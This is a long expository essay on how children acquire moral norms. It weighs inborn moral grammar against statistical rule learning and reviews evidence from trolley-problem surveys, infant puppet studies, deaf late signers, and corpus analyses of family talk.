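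## Two theories modelled on language learning: inborn moral grammar and statistical inference

Adults seldom list the exceptions to the rule against hurting people, so a child who hears that one boy deserved his beating and another did not has to work them out. She faces a similar task when she learns to talk. An English speaker can say "Frank's foolish", but not "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Hauser, Young and Cushman write in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* that small children never make this mistake, though nobody teaches them to avoid it.

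Protagoras thought that asking for a teacher of virtue was like asking for a teacher of Greek, but he did not say how anyone learns Greek. Linguists disagree about how children learn a language, and each side has inspired a theory of morality. According to one theory, children are born with part of morality, as they are with part of grammar; according to the other, they infer both from examples by a kind of unconscious statistics. If the first theory is right, Protagoras's comparison counts against the immersion view, because children do not learn even Greek entirely from other people.

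### Knowing a rule without being able to state it

The American linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear is too patchy and full of mistakes to teach them grammar by itself. He thought they must be born with principles that fit any human language, and that experience only fills in the details. Hauser and colleagues use one such principle to explain why no child shortens "more foolish than Joe is" to "more foolish than Joe's". They say the sound "'s" is too small to stand without a word after it.

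The political philosopher John Rawls compared ethics with grammar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Native speakers can tell which sentences are well formed, but the principles behind this ability go far beyond any rules they could recite. Rawls thought the same was probably true of people's sense of justice, and that common-sense precepts would not be enough to describe it.

The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser turned this remark into a research programme. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, distinguished the principles people use to judge an act from the principles they mention when asked to explain. Kohlberg had relied on people's explanations of what Heinz should do, whereas Mikhail and colleagues relied only on whether people judged an act permissible, much as a linguist asks whether a sentence sounds right.

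The theory allows for moral disagreement. Hauser and colleagues suggest that all children start with the same principles and that each culture sets its own exceptions. Every society forbids killing in general, for example, but people in the American South once accepted that a husband could restore his honour by killing a wife he had caught with another man. Hauser and colleagues don't say how many exceptions a culture could set, so it is hard to tell which moral codes their theory rules out.

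### Four runaway trolleys

To find the hidden principles, Hauser and colleagues put four stories on a website. In each, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander or passenger can save them at the cost of one life. In one story, Denise can turn the trolley onto a side track where one person is standing. In another, Frank can shove a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Of about 5,000 people, 89% thought it permissible for Denise to turn the trolley, and 11% thought it permissible for Frank to shove the man. The gap appeared among men and women, believers and atheists, and people with every level of schooling.

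Neither "never kill" nor "save as many people as you can" fits both verdicts. But Frank's act differs from Denise's in several ways; for example, he has to push somebody with his own hands. The other two stories remove most of these differences. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track with a man on it. In Ned's story, the man is heavy enough to slow the trolley, so the five survive only because it hits him. In Oscar's story, a heavy object behind the man slows the trolley, and the man happens to be in the way. Of the participants, 55% thought it permissible for Ned to throw the switch, and 72% thought it permissible for Oscar.

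Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, explained verdicts like these by supposing that people unconsciously know two legal rules. One forbids intentional battery, which is roughly deliberate harmful contact without the victim's consent. The other, the *principle of double effect*, makes it worse to use harm as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. To apply these rules, people must break an act into parts, which Mikhail and colleagues drew as a tree. Ned stops the trolley and saves the five by running it into the man. Oscar stops it by running it into the heavy object, so the man's death goes on a separate branch as a side effect.

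Few participants could explain these judgements. Hauser and colleagues asked people who had judged two stories differently to say why, and accepted any answer that pointed to a factual difference between the stories, but only 30% gave one for Denise and Frank, and 13% for Ned and Oscar. Others said things like "It was a gut feeling". The 125 people whom Mikhail and colleagues had tested in the 1990s were also unable to state the principles behind their verdicts, and often seemed puzzled by how strong their intuitions were.

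These results are good evidence that people judge by distinctions they cannot put into words, but weaker evidence for a principle that everyone shares. Most participants came from English-speaking countries, and more than half judged it permissible for Ned to use a man as a brake, which the principle of double effect should forbid. Hauser and colleagues can attribute some of these answers to distraction or confusion, since people also make slips when they speak, but English speakers show nothing like this 55 to 45 split over whether "Him loves her" is grammatical.

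### The argument from limited evidence

Nativists use verdicts like these to argue that part of morality is inborn. People judge harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect, but most can't state this distinction, so their parents can't have taught it to them in words. They also can't have learned it from experience alone, because a child comes across few cases, and many other rules would fit those cases equally well. Philosophers call this the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*, and Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, still counts it among the main elements of the theory.

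Mikhail and colleagues claimed in 1998 that nobody explicitly teaches the principles, and concluded almost directly that these principles grow out of an inborn faculty. But children learn many things that nobody explicitly teaches, such as how close to stand to a stranger. The argument therefore depends on whether children see and hear too little to learn the principles from experience, and adults' judgments about trolley problems cannot establish that. Hauser and colleagues list this question as open. Mikhail wrote in 2007 that the evidence as a whole gave "at least modest support" to the idea of an inborn moral faculty but was not conclusive.

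Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate*, suspects that people find the idea that morality is innate almost irresistible partly because it makes the human species look nobler. The idea could also explain why people everywhere seem to have moral rules, though the reason might simply be that no group can live together without them.

### What three Dalmatians can teach

According to the rival theory, children have enough evidence to learn moral rules. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, illustrates this with a study of how three- and four-year-olds learn words. Children who heard a made-up word applied to one Dalmatian took it to mean dogs in general, while those who heard it applied to three Dalmatians took it to mean only Dalmatians. Nobody told them that the word did not apply to poodles, but if it had meant "dog", the three examples would probably have included another breed.

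Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argued that children use the same reasoning to interpret moral rules. Shaun Nichols, who had earlier stressed the part that feelings play in morality, developed the theory in a 2021 book. Statisticians call the reasoning the *size principle*. If a rule covers a certain number of kinds of case, its size, and a learner sees n examples drawn at random from them, then

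probability of the examples, if that is the rule = (1/size)ⁿ

A rule that covers fewer cases spreads its probability over fewer possibilities, so each one is more likely. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains this with dice. A friend on the phone picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but they are about 460 times as likely with a six-sided die as with a ten-sided one.

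Suppose a girl is learning a rule about other children's toys. On the narrow interpretation, it forbids her to break them, which she could do in four ways: by dropping them, stamping on them, throwing them or pulling them apart. On the broad interpretation, it also forbids her to let them get broken, for instance by leaving them out in the rain or watching the dog chew them. Say this adds eight kinds of case, making twelve. She sees adults scold children three times, always for breaking a toy themselves. The probability of these examples is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, if the rule is narrow, and (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728, if it is broad, so they are 27 times as likely under the narrow rule. Even if the girl first thought the broad rule three times as likely as the narrow one, she should now think the narrow one nine times as likely as the broad one.

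In this way, a child could learn that doing harm is worse than allowing it, a distinction that nativists consider inborn. She could also revise her conclusion. If an adult scolded her for letting the dog have a toy, she would have to give up the narrow rule because it does not cover that case.

The same reasoning could produce the distinction between Ned and Oscar. In May's example, a pupil either makes a classmate cry on purpose, to create a diversion, or sets off the fire alarm knowing that it will make her cry. People intend only some of the harms they foresee, so a child who hears adults condemn mainly intended harms should infer a rule against intended harms rather than all foreseen ones.

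All this depends on whether the examples are a fair sample. As Lopez explains, a learner who finds it suspicious that all three examples are Dalmatians assumes that whoever chose them was picking from everything the word covers. Parents instead scold what they happen to notice, and a broken toy on the floor is easier to notice than a child who stood by while the dog chewed it. If parents commented only on breakages whatever the rule was, the three scoldings would fit both rules equally well, and the odds of 27 to 1 would become even. A child who overlooked this would be more confident in her conclusion than she should be.

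### Experiments with invented rules

Researchers have tested the theory by teaching people new rules and seeing how far they extend them. In the 2016 research by Nichols and colleagues, participants learned of only one violation, in which someone caused an outcome on purpose, and inferred that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it. The size principle alone cannot explain this. In the case of the toys, one example would favour the narrow rule by only 3 to 1, so a learner who initially favoured the broad rule by 3 to 1 would end up undecided. Before they saw the example, the participants probably already expected the rule to be about what people do rather than what they allow.

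Nativists can say that this expectation is inborn. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn it. Someone who has opened several boxes of chocolates and found only one flavour in each will expect the next box to have only one too, even if she can't guess which. In the same way, people find that most of the rules they meet forbid doing something, and they come to expect that a new rule will too. Ayars and Nichols call such an expectation about rules in general an *overhypothesis*.

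They tested it in three studies. In the first, some participants learned three rules against causing an outcome, and others learned three rules against allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that the next rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. In the second study, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. The third study used laws that hold people responsible even for accidents. Participants who had seen examples of these laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

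These studies show that experience can change what people expect of a rule. But experience might also change an inborn expectation, so the studies don't show that people learned their original expectations. An overhypothesis also can't help a child with her first rules, because she has no earlier ones to generalise from.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied norms that apply to some groups and not to others. Their opening example is the Mbuti, a people of the Congo forest, who thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. Many psychologists think people have a tribal bias that leads them to assume any group's rules apply only within that group. Partington and colleagues asked whether people might instead infer how widely a rule applies from the examples they see.

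They showed 480 adults an island with about a hundred inhabitants, divided in most versions into Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore an item such as a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, each labelled as breaking a rule. When that group made up 20% of the islanders, participants said 28% of the time that a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. This rose to 39% when the group made up half the island, and to 48% when it made up 80%. A tribal bias would not explain the rise, since only the sizes of the groups changed, not their behaviour.

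The effect is in the direction the size principle predicts, but it is much smaller. Someone who followed the formula and began with no preference would have extended the rule to the other group 0.1%, 6% and 29% of the time. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start out inclined to think that rules apply to everyone. However, no fixed inclination fits all the figures, because it would have to be about 240 to 1 to explain the answers about the smallest group and only a little over 2 to 1 for the largest. The answers are closer to what the formula gives for one example (17%, 33% and 44%), so the adults may have thought that three more offenders from the same group added little information.

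Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children aged five to eight, using only the 20% and 80% groups. Seven- and eight-year-olds confined the rule to the offenders' group in 33% of trials when that group was small and 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, confining it to the offenders' group in 8% of trials when the group was small and 15% when it was large. These figures exclude the 22% of trials in which a child didn't apply the rule even to another ribbon-wearer from the offenders' own group. When the children had to state the rule in their own words, even the younger ones took some account of the groups' sizes.

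The results for the younger children are awkward for Nichols. In most studies, children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones by their fourth birthday, as Turiel found. An ability that hardly affects their judgments about rules until seven can't easily explain how they make that distinction. Nichols can answer that three-year-olds already reason this way about words, and that small children may be so sure rules apply to everyone that four examples don't change their minds.

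The experiment is also less relevant to the Mbuti than it seems, because it was about who has to obey a rule, whereas the Mbuti rule is about whom people may steal from. A child might assume that everybody must obey a rule against stealing and still think it protects only her own people.

### Learning which rules hold everywhere

Nichols offers another explanation of Turiel's results. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report experiments in which people used the amount of agreement about a moral claim to infer whether it was true for everyone or only for some groups. Nichols compares this with learning about the seasons. An Australian child may think that July is a winter month everywhere until she hears people in films call it a summer month. She and the people in the films can both be right if the season depends on the hemisphere. In the same way, a child who finds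 that everyone condemns hitting will think it is wrong everywhere, but if she discovers that other schools allow pyjamas, she will think her school's rule against them is local.

This fits the children from strict religious communities, who may well have known that other faiths worship on other days. It would also explain why the people of Bhubaneswar thought widows should never eat fish, since they seldom met anyone who disagreed. But it implies that the girl in the devout village, who has only heard people condemn heretics, will conclude that heresy is wrong everywhere. Her elders' agreement would be evidence for that only if they had reached their views separately, but they all learned them from one another.

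### Where the candidate rules come from

A learner can use the size principle to choose between rules, but she must already have some rules to choose from. Partington and colleagues gave their model only two rules, one for the offenders' group and one for everybody. A real child could consider any number of rules, including ones that apply only on weekdays or only to red toys.

The formula gives the highest score to the rule that covers only what the child has already seen. If she saw adults scold children for dropping, stamping on and throwing toys, a rule against exactly those three acts would give the examples a probability of (1/3)³, or 1 in 27, compared with 1 in 64 for the rule against breaking toys. Partington and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and quote an earlier paper's remark that the best hypothesis would then require "no generalization at all". Something besides the formula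 has to steer the child towards sensible rules, and nativists say that it is inborn.

They also point out that a child cannot even consider a rule against intentionally causing harm unless she has the ideas of an agent, an intention, a cause and wrongness. Nichols's theory assumes that she already has these ideas. His best reply is that most of them aren't specific to morality. A child needs the idea of an intention to understand why her father is looking for his keys, and to play a board game she needs the idea that some moves aren't allowed. Lopez similarly thinks that children probably have inborn social capacities, including a readiness to deal with norms, but that these aren't restricted to morality. Both sides therefore accept that children bring something inborn to learning rules, but they disagree about whether any of it is specifically moral.

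A harder objection is that Nichols shows only how children *could* learn moral distinctions. Nativists think such learning is unlikely rather than impossible, given how much children come to know. An ordinary adult's morality covers self-defence, honest mistakes, acts done under threat, reckless risks and a duty to rescue. To judge such cases, people have to compare what someone did with what he could have done. The experiments with ribbons and invented rules test nothing so complicated, and the adults who took part had been learning rules all their lives.

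May doubts that the narrow rules are even typical. People often wrong each other by failing to do something, such as repay a debt, wash the dishes or remember a birthday. Nichols can say that children learn these broader rules because somebody complains when they forget, but then he needs evidence that children hear enough of these complaints about the right things.

### Taught and rational

May calls Nichols's theory both empiricist and rationalist. It is empiricist because it assumes no inborn moral rules and because the evidence comes from other people. Nichols thinks rules like "respect your elders" could not come from reward and punishment alone. As May quotes him, only "a sadistic parent" would rely on those instead of just telling a child the rule. May replies that children probably need reward and punishment as well as instruction, because parents who forbid lying seldom add that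 white lies are all right. A child may learn that partly from seeing that nobody punishes white lies, and from finding that the ones she is told don't hurt her much.

Children also learn from what adults leave out. As Paladino (2023) explains in a Spanish review of the book, Nichols thinks people who hear only prohibitions infer that everything else is permitted, while people who hear only permissions infer that everything else is forbidden. If a boy is in his grandmother's study and she tells him "you may touch the globe", he will probably leave the clock alone. Mikhail thinks the inborn grammar includes the presumption that people may do whatever no rule forbids. Nichols thinks children learn this presumption because adults mostly tell them what not to do.

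In *Rational Rules*, Nichols (2021) counts the child's learning as rational because it is sound inference from evidence. She need not be aware of the inference, and different evidence would lead her to a different rule. Paladino contrasts this with rationality in modern moral philosophy. Kant's borrower uses reason to find out whether he may make a false promise, whereas Nichols's child uses it to find out which promises the people around her condemn. She therefore both learns her norms from what other people say and do, as the immersion view holds, and works them out by reasoning.

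But a child can correctly infer what her elders forbid and still learn a terrible rule. A reader of Lopez's essay made this objection, citing the passage in Deuteronomy that orders people to stone a betrothed woman and her lover. An ancient Israelite could correctly infer her people's law from that passage. If she also concluded that the punishment was just, the reader argued, a learned moral sense would give her no way to discover her mistake. An inborn moral sense would help her only if it were more merciful than the law, which the theory of moral grammar does not guarantee.

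Nichols accepts that learning a rule rationally does not make it a good one. He adds a second test, whether the rule helps people achieve their shared aims. Paladino lists some relevant factors, such as whether the rule is simple, suits people's emotions and feels fair to them. Prohibitions tend to pass this test because they are easier to follow than rules that tell people to bring about the best result. This explains why such rules last, but slave owners also had simple rules that served their shared aims.

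May thinks that people can improve on the rules they learned, but that this takes a different kind of reasoning from working out which rule their elders meant to teach them. Over a few decades, Americans of all ages became far more accepting of gay people, and May doubts that any authority had told them to. Many had a daughter or friend who came out, and they could not go on condemning strangers for what they accepted in someone they loved.

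## How much moral judgment exists before or without language

If part of morality is inborn, as nativists think, it might show in babies, who have had little time to learn rules. If the immersion view is right and people can have moral norms only through language, babies should have none, and neither should people who grow up without a language.

To run this test, we need some idea of what a moral judgment would look like in someone who can't talk. A baby might prefer gentle people to rough ones in the same way she prefers banana to spinach, without thinking the rough ones did anything wrong. To judge them morally, she would have to treat a rough act as something the person should not have done. She could show this without words by protesting when someone hurts a stranger, or by being upset with herself after she has hurt somebody. McDowell and Taylor would require more, but if we defined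 moral judgment as something that requires language, we would be assuming the answer to the question we are testing.

### Babies and the hill

In 2007, the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old babies a puppet show in which a climber tried to get up a steep hill and failed. Sometimes a helper pushed it to the top, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it back down. When the babies were then offered the helper and the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. In further tests, babies chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that the ability to evaluate individuals by how they treat others is innate.

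Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, so the babies may just have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the effect of the bouncing with that of cues to the climber's goal, and reported that the babies' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards that goal.

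Other laboratories had trouble finding any preference for helpers. In a related experiment, a puppet struggled to open a box, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the character who helped. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat this result and failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment using animated videos supplied by Hamlin's group. Hamlin also watched recordings of the pilot sessions and confirmed that the procedure was close enough to the original. In their study, 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, compared with 23 of 32 when Hamlin's own laboratory had used the same videos.

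By far the largest attempt is *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by Kelsey Lucca and a team that included Hamlin. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 of them in the analysis. When the characters pushed a climber, 49.34% of the infants preferred the helper. When they pushed a lifeless object, so nobody was being helped, 55.85% preferred the character who pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The team excluded 44% of the babies, which is a lot, but there is no obvious reason why those babies would have favoured the helper.

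### Bears, rabbits and lockdowns

Hamlin is still pursuing the idea. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 24 babies at home over video calls. The babies watched a show in which a bear drops its ball, and one rabbit always gives it back while another always runs off with it. Both rabbits then appeared on the screen for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" The babies looked at the helpful rabbit for about 10 seconds on average and at the other for less than 7, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helpful one.

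Woo and colleagues suggest several reasons why they succeeded where others failed. The ball story may work better than the hill story. Looking may also be a more sensitive measure than reaching, because a baby reaches only once but can look back and forth for half a minute. And babies who have to reach towards a stranger may be too wary to choose properly, especially if they were born around the Covid lockdowns, as many in the 37-laboratory study may have been.

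The lockdowns cannot explain the earlier failures, since Schlingloff and colleagues tested their infants in 2018. The other two explanations are plausible. But looking is weaker evidence of liking than reaching is, because people also stare at things that worry them. A 2018 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) gives another reason for caution. It found an overall preference for helpers across 26 studies, but larger effects in those by Hamlin and her collaborators. Woo and colleagues think the overall preference is robust even when the failures are counted. Their view would be more convincing if laboratories with no connection to Hamlin had also obtained the new result.

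Woo and colleagues also tested how babies respond to characters who are sometimes nice and sometimes nasty. In a second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite, while the other rabbit was consistent. The 48 babies looked longer on average at the rabbit that had helped more, but only 27 of them did so individually, and another analysis found no reliable preference. They also did not look reliably longer when the rabbit changed its behavior. In a third experiment, the inconsistent act came first, and 35 of 69 babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, about what chance would produce.

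These babies seem to have responded to characters who were wholly pleasant or wholly unpleasant, which is closer to liking somebody than to judging an act. However, Woo and colleagues mention a study in which four-year-olds also failed to distinguish inconsistent characters from consistent ones. Four-year-olds can say that hitting is wrong, so difficulty with inconsistent characters does not show that babies make no moral judgments.

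Some experiments come closer to showing that infants make moral judgments. Schlingloff and colleagues describe studies in which infants preferred someone who helped on purpose to someone who helped by accident, and preferred a character who punished a hinderer to one who was kind to the hinderer. Merely liking nice behaviour would not explain favouring the punisher, but a baby might favour anyone who is unpleasant to a character she dislikes, without thinking that the character deserved it. None of these experiments shows that babies think the hinderer did something it *should* not have done.

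### Late language and deafness

Deaf people who learn a language late can show what they think more easily than babies can. Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, note that at least 90% of deaf children have hearing parents. Few of these parents can sign when the child is born, so some deaf children reach school age, or even adulthood, with almost no language. Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth learn language at the usual age. To isolate the effects of late language, researchers have to compare late signers with these early signers, because a comparison with hearing children would also include the other effects of being deaf among hearing people.

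*Deaf Children's Moral Behavior, Moral Reasoning and Emotion Attribution* (2019) makes the second kind of comparison. Deaf children aged six to eleven did not lie more than hearing children of the same age, but they shared less. Deaf teenagers with about the same vocabulary as the hearing children shared about as much as those children did. This might mean that children become more generous as their language improves, but the teenagers were also several years older. In a second experiment, 20 deaf children did as well as 30 hearing children at moral reasoning, though they did worse at attributing emotions to themselves in moral situations. The moral reasoning result would count against the immersion view only if the deaf children had heard or seen much less talk about right and wrong, and a deaf child with signing parents may have seen as much as any hearing child hears.

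Morgan and Kegl compared early and late signers in Nicaragua. Deaf people there had mostly lived apart from one another until schools for them opened in the late twentieth century, and the pupils created a new sign language. Morgan and Kegl tested 22 signers in the town of Bluefields. Eleven had begun learning the language between the ages of 5 and 10, and the other eleven between 12 and 33.

One test measured *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people. In one of its pictures, a boy is fishing and reeds hide what is on his line. The participant lifts a flap, sees that the boy has caught an old boot, then chooses the picture of what the boy thinks he has caught. Ten of the eleven early learners passed, but only four of the late learners did. The number of years they had been signing made no difference.

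The participants also watched a silent cartoon and retold it in sign. In the cartoon, Mr Koumal sees a rich woman drop a bundle of banknotes and argues with himself about whether to keep it, at one point as a devil and at another as an angel. Morgan and Kegl counted how many of eight mental states, such as doubt or desire, each person mentioned. On this task the late learners did almost as well as the others, averaging 5.6 against 6.6. One late learner who had started to sign at 33 and failed the test with the boot still mentioned seven.

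Anyone who retold that story so fully probably had some idea of why Mr Koumal hesitates. But Morgan and Kegl scored what people said about his mind, and did not ask whether he ought to give the money back. Every late learner had also been signing for at least two years, so we can't tell from the cartoon whether someone who learned to sign at 33 had already felt the pull of conscience at 20 or learned about it at the school in Bluefields.

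### Understanding minds and judging acts

A person can fail a theory-of-mind test and still tell right from wrong. If a girl gives her friend a biscuit without knowing that it contains nuts, and he falls ill, other people have to understand that she had a false belief about the biscuit to excuse her. Objecting when one child pushes another off a swing takes much less understanding. Someone who has trouble with false beliefs might therefore judge honest mistakes too harshly but still condemn cruelty as other people do.

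It is unclear how much trouble late signers have in ordinary life. Endre Begby, in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (2023), argues that researchers should weigh the test results against what they see people do every day, and warns that talk of a social impairment may stigmatise deaf people. Morgan and Kegl's own observations support his argument. The people in Bluefields who failed the test talked daily with the people who passed it about what they believed and wanted.

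Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*, looked at whether learning language late affects the brain. They studied children aged four to twelve who were fluent in American Sign Language, including 12 who were first exposed to it between the ages of three months and seven years. The children watched a woman sign stories while their brains were scanned. In adults, a region near the back of the right side of the brain responds much more to stories about what people think or want than to stories about their looks or friendships. The same was true of children who had signed from birth. In the late signers, the region also responded strongly to the stories about looks and friendships, as it does in younger children, and it was less selective the later a child had first been exposed to language.

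Richardson and colleagues take this as evidence that early conversation helps build theory of mind, and doesn't just help children follow test instructions. But the supporting scans included only eight late signers, and the region's selectivity did not predict how well a child did on the theory-of-mind tests. Adults who had learned to sign late showed no such difference.

The same children also answered some moral questions, which Richardson and colleagues count as part of theory of mind. When the story was told in sign language, the late signers averaged 70% and the native signers 91%, and longer delays went with lower scores. When it was told in pictures with hardly any language, the late signers averaged 74% and the native signers 73%, and the effect of delay was too small to distinguish from chance.

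The natural interpretation is that late signers can judge as well as anyone but find it harder to do so in words. Richardson and colleagues don't accept this for their results as a whole, because all the children did better on false-belief questions in sign than in pictures. They suspect that late signers fell behind on the signed test because it included harder ideas, such as lies and sarcasm. But that can't explain the gap on the moral questions, which were comparable in the two tests. The study had only 12 late signers, some of whom had waited only a few months for language, so neither set of scores supports a firm conclusion.

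### What Theophilus d'Estrella remembered

All these signers already had a language when researchers tested them. In his 1892 paper *Thought Before Language*, the American philosopher and psychologist William James instead relied on one man's memories of life before language. Theophilus d'Estrella, a deaf teacher of drawing in California, had no regular language until he went to school at about nine. He recalled that before then he had wondered about the sun and the moon and had moral feelings. James concluded that people can think about abstract matters, including morality, without words.

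D'Estrella was writing in English more than thirty years later. He had spent most of his life among people who talked about conscience and guilt, and he had only their words for what he had felt as a boy. An adult could easily remember a childhood fear of being caught as knowledge that something was wrong. Wittgenstein raised this doubt about Melville Ballard, another deaf man whose recollections James had used, when he wondered how Ballard could be sure that he had translated his wordless thoughts into words correctly.

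The young d'Estrella communicated in gestures, and the adults around him could show him that they were angry. If his memories are accurate, they show that a child can have moral feelings without a spoken or signed language, but not that he can have them without being taught. Taylor, who counts gesture as language along with speech, could accept that conclusion.

### How much of the immersion view survives

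This evidence is consistent with the weak claim that talk is one of several ways children learn norms. It does not refute the strong claim either, that a being without language would have no moral norms at all, but mainly because nobody has tested that claim properly. The babies show at most a preference, the signers had learned a language before anyone tested them, and d'Estrella's case relies on memory.

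Some deaf adults have never learned a sign language and use only gestures they have worked out with their families. Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola studied such adults and concluded in 2017 that watching other people is not enough to produce an understanding of false beliefs. Testing these adults' moral judgments would reveal more about the strong claim than another puppet show. A researcher could show them pictures of a theft or a beating and see whether they blame the culprit, even when he is somebody they like.

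The moderate claim, that children acquire norms mainly through talk, implies that children who miss years of it should have fewer or cruder norms, at least until they catch up. The picture test gives no clear sign of this, which is weak evidence against any version of the claim that predicts a lasting gap in moral judgment after missing early talk. It is not evidence against the moderate claim itself, because all the late signers had become fluent by then and had had time to learn what they missed. Nativists would also expect late signers to judge as well as anyone else, but they can no longer rely on the hill experiment, which was their best-known evidence from babies.

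## What children take from talk, and what from example and punishment

Unlike the late signers in Nicaragua, who went years without a language, most children hear people talk about right and wrong from the beginning. They also see how people behave and find out what gets them into trouble. A girl who waits her turn at the slide may do so because her mother told her to, because she noticed that other children wait, or because a teacher once sent her to the back of the queue. Usually all three have happened, so it is hard to say how much talk contributed.

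### Discipline and the teacher's voice

Durkheim put discipline and group membership first, but he also thought words mattered. In *Education and Sociology* (1922), he wrote that people who learn a language also learn "an entire system of ideas, neatly classified", which they inherit from earlier generations.

But having the idea of a duty does not make anyone do it. Durkheim thought that infants start with feelings that concern only themselves, and that society has to create a second, social self in each of them. In *Moral Education* (1961), a translation of lectures from 1902–3, he argued that this begins with discipline, which means acting regularly and feeling that a rule has authority over one's own wishes. It also requires attachment to a group, because he thought people who serve only themselves are not acting morally. Eventually, in his view, people should understand the reasons for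 the rules and accept them freely.

Durkheim wanted schools to teach morality because he thought families were too indulgent. In his view, a child should learn to hear the authority of duty in her teacher's speech and submit to it, so that she can later find the same authority in her own conscience. On this account, words have their effect because of who says them. Durkheim thought even punishment works more by expressing blame than by hurting the child, and in that respect it resembles talk.

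This fits some rules better than others. The five-year-old who said that hitting would be wrong even if someone in charge allowed it was not deferring to authority. Durkheim also thought that the balance between habit and understanding depends on the society. Where life changes little, people can follow custom without thinking, but in a complex society they need intelligence to apply the rules. If he was right, children in a large modern city need more explanation than children in a village where everyone lives much the same way, and talk contributes more in some societies than in others.

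### An inborn readiness to pick up rules

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, the philosophers Sripada and Stich (2012) credit newborns with much more than the vague tendencies Durkheim allowed them. They propose that people are born with two linked mechanisms. One detects signs that the people nearby have a norm and infers what it requires. The other stores the norm and makes the person want to comply with it for its own sake and to punish anyone who breaks it. People learn norms this way automatically and cannot choose to stop.

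Unlike Mikhail's moral grammar, these mechanisms need no built-in rules, so they can work in very different societies. Sripada and Stich contrast the Semai of the Malaysian rainforest, who forbid hitting and even insults, with the Yanomamö of South America, who admire bravado in a fight. Sripada and Stich don't count "murder is wrong" as a norm the two peoples share, because a child who knows the word still has to learn which killings her own people permit.

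As evidence that the wish to punish is inborn, Sripada and Stich point out that adults tell children not to hit babies but seldom tell them to be angry with people who do, and that the children get angry anyway. They also describe a 2002 experiment in which 240 adults played an investment game in groups of four and could pay one unit of money to take three units from another player. The groups changed after every round and the players were anonymous, so nobody could gain by punishing a selfish player, yet 84% of the players punished someone at least once in six rounds. This is good evidence that people don't punish only out of self-interest, but weaker evidence that the motive is inborn. Children who are never told to punish have still seen a great deal of punishment, much of it directed at them, and may have learned from example.

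Kelly and Stich (2008) explain in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* that people also follow many rules for other reasons. A boy who keeps his elbows off the table only while his grandmother is watching follows her rule out of prudence, and on this theory he has not acquired a norm.

The theory leaves open how a child recognises that there is a norm to learn. Sripada and Stich doubt that she has to see punishment, because children learn some rules before they have seen anyone break them. They think explicit instruction is at least part of the answer. Their theory is therefore compatible with the immersion view of where a child's norms come from, but they deny that words supply the motive to follow those norms.

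### A million utterances

In *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched transcripts of English-speaking children aged one to six talking with their caregivers to find out how families talk about morality. The transcripts contained 384,695 utterances by children and 626,407 by adults.

The researchers began with a dictionary of about 2,000 English words connected with morality, based on *moral foundations theory*, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, authority and subversion, loyalty and betrayal, and purity and degradation. About 31,000 different utterances, or 3% of the total, contained at least one of these words. Some of the words also have non-moral meanings, such as "fair" for a place with rides, so the researchers grouped utterances with similar meanings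 and asked about 250 adults to judge which of 1,371 examples were moral. They used these answers to label the rest automatically.

At age one, care and harm made up more than 95% of the children's moral talk. Fairness and cheating rose gradually to more than 10% by age six. Authority reached 5% by age five, and loyalty never exceeded 2%.

The children talked more about cheating, while the adults talked more about fairness and things being dirty, so the children were not simply repeating what the adults said. "It's not fair" was more common in the children's speech than any positive use of "fair", and the adults said "should" and "must" much more often. Ramezani and colleagues suggest that the adults were trying to teach fairness. The children seem mostly to have been complaining, which fits Turiel's view that children start from wrongs they have suffered. But they may have learned the complaint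 from brothers, sisters and friends, whose conversations with them were not in the collection.

Children used words like "mine" and "yours" most often at age two, but their moral uses of these words were most common at three. We would expect this if, as Wittgenstein's followers think, "that's mine" starts as a replacement for a howl and only later becomes a claim that others should respect.

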